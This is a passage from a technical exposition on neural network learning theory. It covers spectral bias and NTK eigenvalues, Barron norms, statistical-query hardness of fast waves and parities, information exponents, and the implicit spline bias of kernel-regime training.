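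Low-frequency noise made the predictions worse, especially at larger amplitudes β. With high-frequency noise, the validation error fell to a low value early in training and then rose again, because the network learned the clean labels before the noise. The lowest value hardly depended on β. "High" is relative here, because an image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28. At k = 0.5, which Rahaman and colleagues count among the higher frequencies, the wave therefore completes little more than two periods.

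A second version defined frequency more generally, using the eigenvectors of a Gaussian kernel matrix, which can be computed for any set of inputs. These eigenvectors resemble waves and oscillate faster as their eigenvalues get smaller. Rahaman and colleagues added noise made mostly of the fast eigenvectors to the labels. The network matched the clean labels after about 200 iterations, when the validation error was lowest, and fitted the noise only later.

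*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to prefer such eigenvectors to ordinary waves. In d dimensions there are on the order of 2^d well-separated frequency vectors of length at most 1, but at most N waves can be linearly independent on N data points. With 784 input dimensions, no dataset is large enough to distinguish even the low frequencies.

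### Why each frequency has its own rate

In the kernel regime, we can calculate the training time of each frequency. Let e(x) be the error at a training point x, meaning the output minus the target. A gradient step that corrects the error at one point also changes the output at other points. The NTK, written K(x, x′), measures this influence. It multiplies the derivative of the output at x with respect to each trained weight by the same derivative at x′, and adds up the products. A step of size η on half the average squared error changes the errors to

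new e(x) = e(x) − (η/n) [K(x, x₁) e(x₁) + … + K(x, xₙ) e(xₙ)]

K stays nearly fixed in this regime. An eigenvector of the matrix K/n is a pattern of errors that the matrix only rescales, by a factor λ. Each step therefore multiplies this pattern by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps the remaining share is

(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ exp(−ηλt)

Any initial error is a sum of eigenvectors, each shrinking at its own rate. Reducing one of them to a fraction ε of its initial size takes about ln(1/ε)/(ηλ) steps, whatever its amplitude. This agrees with the order in which Rahaman and colleagues found that frequencies of unequal amplitude were learned, although their network was deep and they used Adam.

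Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs lie on a circle. They train the input weights and biases and keep the output weights fixed. A unit transmits influence between two points only if it is active at both. The biases start at zero, so for two points at an angle θ this is the case for a share (π − θ)/(2π) of the units. The kernel is

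K(θ) = (1 + cos θ)/2 × (π − |θ|)/(2π)

Since K depends only on the angle between the points, its eigenvectors for evenly spread data are the waves cos kθ and sin kθ. The eigenvalue for frequency k is the average of K(θ) cos kθ over the circle. The factor π − |θ| is a triangular bump, and its Fourier coefficients decay like 1/k², as they do for the hat function. Multiplying by cos θ only shifts frequencies by 1. For k ≥ 2, the result is, up to a convention-dependent constant,

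λ = 1/(2π²k²) for odd k

λ = (k² + 1)/(2π²(k² − 1)²) for even k

The training time therefore grows as k². With η = 1, which is small enough for stable training, the formula gives:

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue λ | Steps to reduce the error to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 105 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 780 |
| 14 | 0.00026 | 11,400 |
| 50 | 0.000020 | 148,000 |

To test the k² law, Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves, using 1,001 points, until the error had fallen to 5%. They then estimated the exponent of k at which the number of passes through the data grew. The exponent was 1.94 for a two-layer network with biases and 2.15 for one without. For deeper networks, which received the circle at a random rotation in 30 dimensions, it was 1.94 with five hidden layers and 2.11 for a residual network with ten. A residual network trained with a classification loss gave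 2.34. The theorem behind the calculation requires a number of units of order n⁷ or more, which is 10^21 for 1,001 points, but the two-layer networks roughly followed the law with only 4,000.

In a run on the sum of two waves, the network fitted frequency 4 after 50 passes through the data, but took about 22,000 to fit the full function, including frequency 14. That is a ratio of 440, while the table predicts 15. The run confirms that the network learns the lower frequency first, but it isn't a good test of the exponent because Basri and colleagues give these times as an illustration, without a common error threshold.

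A deep network trained on data with a gap filled the gap with a low-frequency wave, although a more direct curve was available. The direct curve looks simple but contains some high frequencies.

### Frequencies that a network cannot represent

An error that hardly shrinks may mean that training is slow, or that the network can't represent the target at all. Two-layer networks without biases provide a clean example of the second kind. A ReLU unit can be split into two parts:

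max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

Without a bias, z = w·x is a wave of frequency 1 on the circle. The other part, |z|, has the same value at opposite points, so it contains only even frequencies. So no sum of such units contains an odd frequency above 1. Basri and colleagues prove the same for spheres in higher dimensions.

A bias-free network can learn cos 4θ but not the slower wave cos 3θ. In one test, a network of 2,000 units fit all 51 data points taken from cos 3θ but swung wildly between them. If the points are evenly spaced, they also lie on cos 48θ, an even-frequency wave. When Basri and colleagues used gradient descent to train bias-free networks on odd frequencies from 3 up, even the training error hardly fell. Networks with biases learn odd frequencies at nearly the same rates as even ones.

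Sometimes adding units is enough to fit a wave. A shallow ReLU network needs about two units per period, as with the triangular waves mentioned earlier, and more training steps don't change this requirement.

Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, separate the two causes for models with fixed basis functions and trainable coefficients. The capacity ℓ of a frequency is the share of the wave's squared length that the basis can represent. Its speed is the average eigenvalue over the represented part. Suppose the target is a single wave and training starts from zero. After t steps, the model's amplitude at the target's frequency, relative to the target, is

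ℓ (1 − ρ(t))

where ρ falls from 1 to 0 as training approaches the best available fit. If ℓ = 0.01, the amplitude never exceeds one percent of the target's, even if ρ reaches zero within a few steps. To measure speed, one has to compare the error with the best attainable error and not with zero.

Once they remove this effect, lower frequencies are learned first only under further conditions. If the basis functions are orthogonal waves with norm 1, every eigenvalue is 1. With a step size of 0.01, the error at every frequency shrinks by one percent per step. Wang and Gu confirmed this in one, two and three dimensions. If we instead multiply the basis wave of frequency k by (1 + k)^(−p), its eigenvalue becomes (1 + k)^(−2p), so lower frequencies are learned first for every positive p.

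For other bases, an ordinary wave is usually a mixture of eigenvectors, and Wang and Gu bound its training time from above and below. One frequency is certain to train faster than another if its upper bound lies below the other's lower bound. With 64 Legendre polynomials as the basis, this condition holds for 206 of the 496 possible pairs of 32 frequencies, and the lower frequency trains faster in all 206. The same may be true of the remaining pairs, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a run with two waves of equal amplitude, one with 19 times the frequency of the other, the lower-frequency wave took 6 steps and the higher-frequency wave took 111. Wang and Gu warn that a large difference in amplitude can change the order, because waves that are not eigenvectors affect each other's errors.

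### Data and design choices that change the order

**Uneven data.** Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, calculated the eigenvectors for data on a circle whose density p is constant on each of several arcs. On each arc, an eigenvector f satisfies

f″ = −(p/(πλ)) f

so it oscillates with frequency √(p/(πλ)). The whole eigenvector trains at one rate. An arc with four times the density therefore reaches twice the frequency in the same time, and a wave of frequency k takes a time of order k²/p.

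In one example, the network needed 40 passes to fit a slow wave where data were sparse. By then it had also fitted most of a fast wave where data were dense. If the fast wave is noise, training cannot be stopped at a point where the network has fitted all of the signal and none of the noise.

Rahaman and colleagues placed points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. At position z along the curve, the distance from the centre is 1 + ½ sin(2πLz), where L is the number of petals. The targets were sums of waves in z with frequencies from 20 to 200. Networks learned the high frequencies more easily as L grew.

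With 20 petals, for example, the wave sin(2π·20z) equals 2(|x| − 1) on the curve. The wave oscillates 20 times along the curve, but as a function on the plane, 2(|x| − 1) depends only on the length of x and belongs to Barron space. The frequency that matters for training is that of the simplest function of the inputs that fits the data.

A test on MNIST supported the same conclusion, as networks fitted random targets more easily on reconstructed digits, which lie on a curved 64-dimensional surface, than on random points in a flat one. Rahaman and colleagues also examined a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They searched for paths between images that the network put in the same class, including images altered to fool it. For every pair they tried, they found a path that crossed no class boundary, and these paths were on average only 3 percent longer than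 straight lines. One would expect this of a low-frequency function, but the evidence is indirect.

**Activation and trained layer.** The derivative of a ReLU network's output with respect to an input weight contains a step, whose Fourier coefficients decay like 1/k. The kernel multiplies two such derivatives, which gives the eigenvalues of order 1/k². The derivative with respect to an output weight is the ReLU itself, whose coefficients decay like 1/k², so the kernel's eigenvalues are of order 1/k⁴ if we train only the output layer. A sine wave of twice the frequency then takes 16 times as long to learn, instead of 4 times.

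Hong and colleagues prove a corresponding result for n evenly spaced ReLU units on an interval, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows like n⁴. With a narrow triangular bump matched to the spacing as the activation, the ratio stays bounded. They therefore predicted that this "Hat" activation would remove the spectral bias. In networks of 8,000 units trained on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, the bias appeared with ReLU and tanh but not with Hat. The Hat network also started from weights eight times as large, so this experiment alone can't show that the activation caused the difference.

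Initialisation also matters in deep networks. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) studies activations such as tanh and sine at a critical setting of the initial weight and bias variances. As depth grows in very wide networks, the kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs. How a randomly initialised network separates inputs therefore determines which patterns it learns quickly.

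**Local features and other losses.** *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) multiplies each ReLU feature by a bump that restricts it to a small window. In regression with models of equal size, this reduced the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of learning from 190,000 to 4.5, and the benefit remained when the hidden layer was trainable. With a loss that measures errors in slope, as is common for differential equations, the same features reversed the order of learning, so the model learned high frequencies first.

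Dolean also notes that two popular methods, sine activations and Fourier features (which feed the network sines and cosines of the inputs), concentrate the kernel on a tunable band of frequencies. By the formula 1 − ηλ, if the eigenvalues are largest near frequency 20, training fits frequency 20 before frequency 1. The low-frequency preference of ordinary networks therefore comes from their features and weights, not from gradient descent itself.

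### The norm of a wave in many dimensions

Barron's theory also ranks waves by frequency. Take cos(k u·x), where u is a vector of length one and k now counts radians per unit of distance. It is the sum of two complex waves with frequency vectors ku and −ku and weight ½ each, so its first-order spectral Barron norm is

C = k/2 + k/2 = k

for any number of inputs. No extension beyond the domain can lower it, provided the domain contains a point where the slope is k, because C is never smaller than the steepest slope. On the unit ball, Barron's bound on the mean squared error is (2k)²/m. For k = 20, it guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 with 160,000 sigmoidal units.

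That number is far higher than necessary. A piecewise linear curve with about 45 kinks stays within 0.1 of the wave everywhere, and ReLU units whose weight vectors point along u can reproduce this curve in any dimension. The ReLU variation norm grows faster than C, roughly as k², because it measures the total change in slope, but it doesn't grow with the number of inputs either.

For a sum of waves, C is at most the sum of each amplitude times its frequency. The ten-wave target with equal amplitudes has C of at most 2π × 275, or about 1,700. For an error of 0.1, Barron's bound would require about 300 million units, while the network that Rahaman and colleagues trained had about 1,500. The bound is far too loose to estimate network size here, but along a line, waves with a larger norm also take longer to learn. On the circle, Barron's number of units and the kernel training time both grow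 as k².

With more inputs, they differ. For data spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, which generalise waves on a circle and also have a frequency k. The 2020 paper by Basri and colleagues gives a training time of order k^d for d inputs on the unit sphere. For three inputs, the experiments in the 2019 paper gave exponents of 2.74 without biases, 2.87 with biases and 3.13 for a deep residual network. Doubling a high frequency has the following effects:

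| Inputs d | Spectral norm of the wave | Barron's bound on units | Kernel training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 2 | × 4 | × 4 |
| 3 | × 2 | × 4 | × 8 |
| 10 | × 2 | × 4 | × 1,024 |
| 100 | × 2 | × 4 | × 10^30 |

With 100 inputs, the high-frequency limit in the last column applies only at frequencies far above those of any practical target, but kernel training is already slow at low frequencies. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million independent spherical harmonics of frequency 4, all with the same eigenvalue. The kernel's eigenvalues add up to K(x, x) = ½, so each of these is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

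On the unit sphere with 100 inputs, u·x typically lies within about 0.1 of zero, so the wave cos(20 u·x) goes through less than one period over most of the data. But about two thirds of its mean square comes from harmonics of frequency 4 or higher. With η = 1, reducing that part of the error to 5% takes at least 26 million steps. On the circle, the same formula has the same C of 20 and contains frequencies up to about 20, but the slowest of them takes about 23,000 steps.

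The kernel's norm explains the difference. An eigenvector with a mean square of 1 has a squared RKHS norm of 1/λ, so its training time is proportional to the squared norm. In the kernel regime, slow training on high-frequency waves in many dimensions is therefore the same difficulty that fixed features have with a single unit in an unknown direction. Turning the network's units towards u would reduce the problem to one input again, where higher frequency slows training only moderately, but no gradient method finds u in a reasonable time when the wave is sufficiently fast.

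## A fast wave in one direction, and parity: small norm, hard training

Suppose the d inputs are independent standard normal variables and the target is the wave sin(d v·x), where v is a unit vector the learner doesn't know. If we rotate the axes so that v lies along the first one, the target becomes sin(d·x₁). For d = 100, the wave completes about 62 periods over the middle 95 percent of the values of v·x.

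By the norms of Barron's theory, this function is fairly simple. As with slower waves, its first-order spectral Barron norm equals its frequency d, and its variation norm on a bounded range is of order d². With 100 inputs, a network of about 900 ReLU units along v can approximate the wave to within 0.1 between v·x = −4 and v·x = 4, and only one Gaussian input in 16,000 falls outside this range. The Rademacher bound on the number of examples is polynomial in d, of order d⁵, though for d = 100 that is 10 billion, ignoring constants.

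Far fewer examples contain enough information to find v. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies the wave cos(2πγ w·x) with an unknown direction w and labels off by at most β. A search over a fine grid of directions succeeds with on the order of d log(γ/β) examples, but its running time is exponential in d, so the obstacle is computation.

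### Why the gradient hardly depends on the direction

Let N be the network's output, f the target and g the derivative of N with respect to one weight. The derivative of half the mean squared error is

E[N g] − E[f g]

Only the second term depends on v. Gradient training can therefore find v only through correlations between the target and functions such as g.

Waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated. For Gaussian inputs and two directions u and v,

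E[sin(d u·x) sin(d v·x)] = ½ [exp(−d²(1 − u·v)) − exp(−d²(1 + u·v))]

With 100 inputs, the correlation coefficient is 0.22 at an angle of 1 degree, 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ at 5 degrees and 10⁻⁶⁶ at 10 degrees. Only about one random direction in 10¹⁷⁵ lies within 1 degree of v.

A single function g can't correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets. If M targets are orthogonal and have mean square at most 1, their squared correlations with g sum to at most G², the mean square of g, so the average is at most G²/M. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this bound for the variance of the whole gradient across targets, for any architecture.

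In 100 dimensions, more than 10⁷⁶ directions can all be at least 10 degrees apart. Their waves aren't exactly orthogonal, which weakens the bound on the average squared signal to about ½ · 10⁻⁶⁶ G². The part of the gradient that depends on v is therefore typically at most 10⁻³³ G in size. Double-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the signal is lost in the rounding.

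*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) proved a general result of this kind for functions that vary periodically along one direction, under smooth input distributions. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues restate it, the variance of the gradient is at most of order e^(−cd) + e^(−cr), where r is the length of the weight vector inside the wave and c is a positive constant. In our example r = d. Shamir notes that the objective may have no bad local minima and still be flat almost everywhere except close to the optimum.

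### The statistical-query bound

A statistical query estimates the average of a chosen function of the input and the label to within a tolerance τ. The lower bounds allow the errors to be adversarial. For the squared loss, each entry of the gradient needs only a correlational query, which estimates E[f g], the average product of the label and a chosen function of the input.

Suppose every g has mean square at most 1, and let V be a bound on its average squared correlation with the possible targets. An answer of 0 is allowed whenever the true correlation is at most τ. One query can therefore get a different answer for at most a share V/τ² of the targets. A method that succeeds on half of them needs at least about

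τ²/(2V) queries

For the fast wave with d = 100, V is ½ · 10⁻⁶⁶. Even if τ is as small as 10⁻¹⁶, the bound is 10³⁴ queries. A network with a million weights makes a million queries per gradient step, so it needs at least 10²⁸ steps.

### Parity

A parity function depends on k of d bits. Its value is 1 if the number S of ones among the k relevant bits is even, and −1 if S is odd. As a function of S it is a zigzag, and with σ(z) = max(0, z) we can write it as

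1 − 2σ(S) + 4σ(S − 1) − 4σ(S − 2) + … ± 4σ(S − k + 1)

A network of k + 1 units, counting the constant as one, exactly represents the parity of k relevant bits. Its path norm, including biases, gives an upper bound of 6k² on the Barron norm. For ten relevant bits, the path norm is 561 for any d.

If we write the bits as −1 and 1, parity is the product of the relevant bits, up to a sign. For uniformly random bits, any two different parities are uncorrelated. There are C(d, k) of them, the number of ways to choose k bits out of d, so V = 1/C(d, k). Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, use V to derive limits on both fixed features and gradient training. Any m fixed features capture on average at most a share m/C(d, k) of a parity's squared length. A network can represent any of these parities with very few units, but its gradient is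 almost the same whichever parity it is trained on.

Now train a network with P weights by noisy gradient descent, in which every entry of the gradient may be wrong by τ. The query bound then requires at least

T = C(d, k) τ² / (2PG²)

steps to succeed on half of the parities, where G is now the largest root-mean-square derivative. For 100 bits, 10,000 weights and τ = G/100, this gives:

| Relevant bits k | Number of parities | Lower bound on steps |
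|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 87,000 |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹² |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The noise assumption matters more here than for the fast wave. With 100 bits there are only 1.3 × 10³⁰ parities, so the bound excludes nothing when the errors are 10⁻¹⁶. In practice the errors come mostly from sampling, and a gradient estimated from n examples has an error of about G/√n.

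Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 10d on parities in which each bit was relevant with probability one half. At around 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train. There are about a billion parities on 30 bits, so the typical signal is about G/33,000, and detecting it would take roughly a billion examples per step.

Parities with few relevant bits are easier than this, because the gradient can reveal the bits separately. Take a unit with equal weights on all d bits. The derivative for bit i's weight contains the average of a product of y·xᵢ and a function of the sum of the bits. Since y is the product of the k relevant bits, y·xᵢ is a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xᵢ cancels, and k + 1 bits if it is not. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives the sizes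 of the average in these two cases as d^(−(k−1)/2) and d^(−(k+1)/2), up to constants. For k = 3 and d = 100 they are 1/100 and 1/10,000, so about 10,000 examples are enough to tell relevant bits from irrelevant ones. Boaz Barak and colleagues used this gap in 2022 to prove that gradient training learns parity in polynomial time when k is fixed.

Parity also shows how training can be hard even when the loss landscape has no bad minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study models that combine their inputs in a tree of multilinear maps, each linear in every argument. These models can represent parity, and for every target they can represent, each local minimum of smallest norm is a global minimum. But a half-learned parity on n bits is a saddle point of order at least n/2. With 100 bits, moving 0.1 away from it lowers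 the loss by at most on the order of 10⁻⁵⁰.

### Which algorithms the barrier applies to

Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parity quickly. If we write the label as 0 or 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2:

y = v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d (mod 2)

The unknown vᵢ is 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 otherwise. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the solution with about 99.9 percent probability, and solving the equations by elimination takes about a million operations. Elimination uses the exact label of each example, while a statistical query returns only an approximate average. Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because adding equations together spreads the errors.

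The fast wave has a similar shortcut. A noiseless label determines w·x up to a sign and an unknown whole number of periods. Song and colleagues find these whole numbers with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, and then solve a linear system for w. This method needs only d + 1 examples, but the labels must be accurate to about exp(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors.

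With errors of size 1/d^C for some constant C, the problem becomes hard for every known kind of algorithm. Song and colleagues prove that any polynomial-time method for it would give a fast quantum algorithm for a lattice problem that modern cryptography relies on. The theorem requires γ ≥ 2√d, which holds for the wave sin(d v·x) when there are at least 158 inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result, with Gaussian noise on the labels, to zigzags that a polynomial number of ReLU units can represent exactly.

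Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lies somewhere between these cases. It processes individual examples, and its errors come from sampling, not from an adversary. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that SGD can even learn parities with a highly artificial network designed for the purpose, so a statistical-query bound doesn't prove that SGD fails.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves directly that the wave sin(u·x) with |u| = √d is hard to learn with SGD. The result covers a sum of units trained by standard SGD on Gaussian inputs, with a step size of at most 1/d and the correlation loss, which depends only on the product of output and target. If d is large enough and the width is polynomial in d, then with high probability the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps.

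Each update adds a multiple of the current input to a unit's weights. As long as the average gradient is negligible, the weights follow something like a random walk, and their alignment with u stays near 1/√d. At that alignment, with 100 inputs, the average gradient is at most about 4 × 10⁻²¹. The theorem holds even if the units are themselves sine waves and so have exactly the right form. But its explicit time bound is weak for moderate d. The expression exp(d^(1/3)) is about 100 for 100 inputs, 22,000 for 1,000 inputs, and over two billion for 10,000.

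### Easy and hard targets with few directions

A single-index target depends on one direction of the input, and a multi-index target depends on a few. Three exponents describe how hard these directions are to find when the target's shape stays fixed as d grows.

The **information exponent** of a target function is the degree of the first polynomial it correlates with in a fixed sequence. For a Gaussian variable z = v·x of variance 1, the sequence is z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on, and these polynomials are uncorrelated with each other. A ReLU unit correlates with z, so its exponent is 1. The function z² exp(−z²) is even, so it doesn't correlate with z or z³ − 3z. It also doesn't correlate with z² − 1, but it does correlate with z⁴ − 6z² + 3, so its exponent is 4.

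With information exponent k, a unit whose alignment with v is about 1/√d has an average gradient of order d^(−(k−1)/2). Sampling noise hides a signal of this size for about d^(k−1) steps. Barzilai and Shamir prove that standard SGD with the correlation loss needs at least this many steps, or d steps if k = 1, up to logarithmic factors. For z² exp(−z²), which has k = 4, the bound at d = 100 is a million steps, ignoring constants.

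The information exponent is of little use for a target that changes with d. The fast wave has information exponent 1, but its correlation with z is d·exp(−d²/2), which is about 10⁻²¹⁶⁹ for 100 inputs.

The **generative exponent** is the lowest degree at which some function of the label correlates with a polynomial, so it accounts for learners that transform the labels first. The target y = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, but the average of y³z is 324, so a learner that cubes the labels can detect the direction at degree 1. Reusing examples can have a similar effect, because later gradients contain powers of the label.

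Transforming the label doesn't always help. For the target z² exp(−z²), the average of z² over all inputs with the same label is exactly 1, so no function of the label can correlate with z² − 1, and the generative exponent is also 4. Transformations don't help with two-valued labels either, because every function of such a label is a linear function of it. For example, squaring the product x₁x₂x₃ of three Gaussian inputs makes it easier to learn, but squaring the product's sign gives 1 for every input.

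**Leap complexity** describes targets that can be learned in stages. The target is written as a sum of products of inputs, and the products are added one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new inputs added at any stage, using the order that makes this number smallest. For bits equal to −1 or 1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each product adds one new bit. Once a network has found x₁, it can use the second term to find x₂, and then the third to find x₃. The parity x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can learn a target of leap L with about d^L examples.

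### How many examples several directions require

Finding an unknown direction in d dimensions always requires at least about d examples. For generative exponent g above 2, the best known efficient methods need on the order of d^(g/2) examples, which matches a lower bound for methods based on low-degree polynomials. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work behind both results. For z² exp(−z²) with 100 inputs, d^(g/2) is 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

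Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can come close to the limit of d examples when the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of unknown directions. The test error tends to zero as d increases, while the number of examples grows like d and the computing time like d², apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. Reading d examples with d inputs each already takes time of order d², so there is little room for improvement. An earlier result for networks, covering a large subclass of these targets, needed about d² examples.

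The training fits the input weights first and then the output weights. Early in the first stage, each gradient step roughly multiplies a unit's weights by a fixed matrix, which is an average of xxᵀ over the examples, weighted by a function of the label. Its large eigenvalues correspond to the target's directions and its small ones to sampling noise, so repeated multiplication removes the noise.

Too many steps do harm, however. If each step multiplies a unit's weight along one direction by twice as much as its weight along another, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of about 1,000 in ten steps. The units then all point along the stronger direction and miss the weaker one. Training has to stop between too few steps and too many, after a number of steps that grows with d.

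The main assumption is that all the directions can be recovered from the matrix at once, which excludes targets that have to be learned in stages. Whether this holds depends partly on the loss, which determines how the labels enter the matrix. With the squared loss, the large-sample matrix for x₁x₂x₃ is zero, but with a loss that treats positive and negative errors differently, all three directions can be recoverable.

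This result is compatible with the failures above because its degree and number of directions stay fixed as d grows. But the fast wave behaves like a polynomial whose degree grows with d, and a parity on half of the bits depends on more bits as d grows.

### Is Barron space too large?

E and colleagues used sin(d·x₁) in 2020 to argue that Barron space is "very likely too large" for studying how two-layer networks train. This function's Barron norm is polynomial in d, but training a network on it takes exponentially long in the statistical-query setting. They left open the problem of finding the right space, one whose functions two-layer networks can learn in polynomial time.

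*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) supports the same conclusion for functions other than waves. It proves that statistical-query methods based on correlations need more than polynomial time to learn some sums of ReLU units with Gaussian inputs.

The exponents describe training more accurately than a norm does, partly because they depend on the input distribution and on how the algorithm uses the labels, both of which the norm leaves out. The same product of three inputs, for example, is easier to learn when the inputs are Gaussian than when they are bits.

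Singh and colleagues keep the variation norm but apply it to the network's hidden units instead of the target. Their effective width is the dimension of the smallest linear space of functions that comes close, in the variation norm, to every unit's output. A thousand nearly identical units have an effective width of about one.

For parity on k bits with gradient errors up to τ, the network has to start with an effective width of order d^(k−1)τ², ignoring logarithmic factors and the signs of the weights. Without that simplification, the proven bound is d^(k−2)τ². Representing the parity takes only about k units, so the extra width is useful for finding the relevant bits.

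If τ² is about 1/n for n examples, the product of effective width and the number of examples has to reach about d^(k−1). For k = 3 and d = 100 bits, that is 10,000. A tenfold increase in effective width would therefore reduce the number of examples needed tenfold. In experiments with three relevant bits out of 5 to 11, the effective width summed over all steps until the network succeeded grew roughly like d², as predicted. This range of d is narrow, and the measured widths are only upper bounds. The theory also assumes that information from successive steps adds up while the units change.

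### Does spectral bias predict these failures?

Kernel training does fail on the fast wave, since with 100 inputs it is already very slow at frequency 20. But the failure also depends on not knowing the direction v. If v is known, then under the k² law a wave of frequency 100 takes only about 10,000 times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1.

An unknown frequency can make a wave hard to learn even with one input. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) considers waves whose frequency is set by one of A possible whole numbers. Training with approximate gradients can't distinguish these numbers until it has run for well over A^(1/6) iterations, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is weak, since it is only about 10 iterations for a million possible numbers.

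Parity doesn't fit the usual meaning of frequency. It equals cos(πS), where S is the sum of the k relevant bits, and completes only one and a half periods as S goes from 0 to 3. Its frequency vector has length π√k, which doubles when k increases from 1 to 4. With 100 input bits, the same increase in k raises the number of possible parities from 100 to 3.9 million.

Degree is a better guide than norm to how hard a function is to train. A parity on k bits is a polynomial of degree k, and the number of such parities on d inputs grows roughly like d^k. The fast wave sin(d v·x) also has a high degree. If we expand it in the polynomials used for the information exponent, its weight is concentrated around degree d², which is 10,000 for 100 inputs.

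*Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2018) uses degree to measure frequency for inputs on a sphere in d dimensions. In this setting, gradient descent reaches the error of the best polynomial of a given degree k. If its tolerances shrink only like a power of 1/d, any statistical-query method needs d^(Ω(k)) queries for some polynomials of degree k, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. Degree doesn't account for learning in stages, since x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the same degree as x₁x₂x₃ but is much easier to learn.

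## A curve through a few points: which solution training selects

A fast wave or a large parity is hard to learn because the gradient contains almost no information about the target. Fitting three data points is difficult for a different reason, because a network with a few units can pass exactly through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) in infinitely many ways, and the solutions can differ everywhere else.

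Two of these solutions, the broken line and the natural cubic spline, are especially useful to compare. The broken line has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope −1 after that. The spline is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with no curvature at its ends. Here it equals (3x − x³)/2 between 0 and 1, and its right half mirrors the left. At x = 0.5, the broken line equals 0.5 and the spline about 0.69.

### The norm that weight decay penalises

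With one input and unpenalised biases, weight decay amounts to a penalty on the sum of |a||w| over the units. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* proves that the smallest sum with which ReLU networks of any width can represent a function f on the whole line is

max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope, where each kink contributes the size of its jump. Each unit changes the slope by |a||w| at its kink, whether it is active to the right or left of the kink. The choice of side affects only the linear part of f. If f has enough kinks, we can choose sides to get the right linear part without increasing the norm. Otherwise, the second term is larger. For example, f(x) = x has no kinks but has slope 1 at both ends, so its norm is 2.

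The broken line is 1 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x). Its slopes at the two ends add to zero, so its norm is the total change in slope, which is 2.

### The penalty implicit in kernel training

In the kernel regime, training minimises a different integral without any explicit penalty. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, derive it in three steps:

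1. A very wide network behaves like a linear model, and gradient descent on a linear model converges to the solution closest to the initial weights.
2. With the usual scaling, the output weights do nearly all of the moving. Training therefore minimises the sum of their squared changes.
3. A unit has its kink at −b/w. To add curvature at x, training has to change the output weights of units with kinks near x. The sum of squares is smallest if many units share the change, so the cost is the squared curvature divided by the supply of kinks.

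The trained function therefore minimises

∫ (f″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx

among all functions that fit the data. Here f₀ is the network's function before training, and ζ(x) is the density of kinks at x times the mean squared input weight of the units there. A network of m units comes within order 1/√m of this solution. The theorem first subtracts a suitable linear function from the data, but Jin and Montúfar show that the result also holds approximately without this adjustment.

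If f₀ is zero, the initial weights and biases are uniformly distributed, and the biases span a wide enough range, then ζ is constant over the data and the solution is the natural cubic spline. With standard Gaussian weights and biases, the penalty 1/ζ is proportional to (1 + x²)², so curvature is penalized 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0. For our three points, about 78 percent of the solution's total change in slope then falls between 0 and 1, compared with 50 percent for the spline.

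### Two scores for two curves

A short calculation finds the minimum of both integrals. Let h be the triangular bump that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. Integration by parts shows that every curve through the three points satisfies

∫ f″(x) h(x) dx = f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = −2

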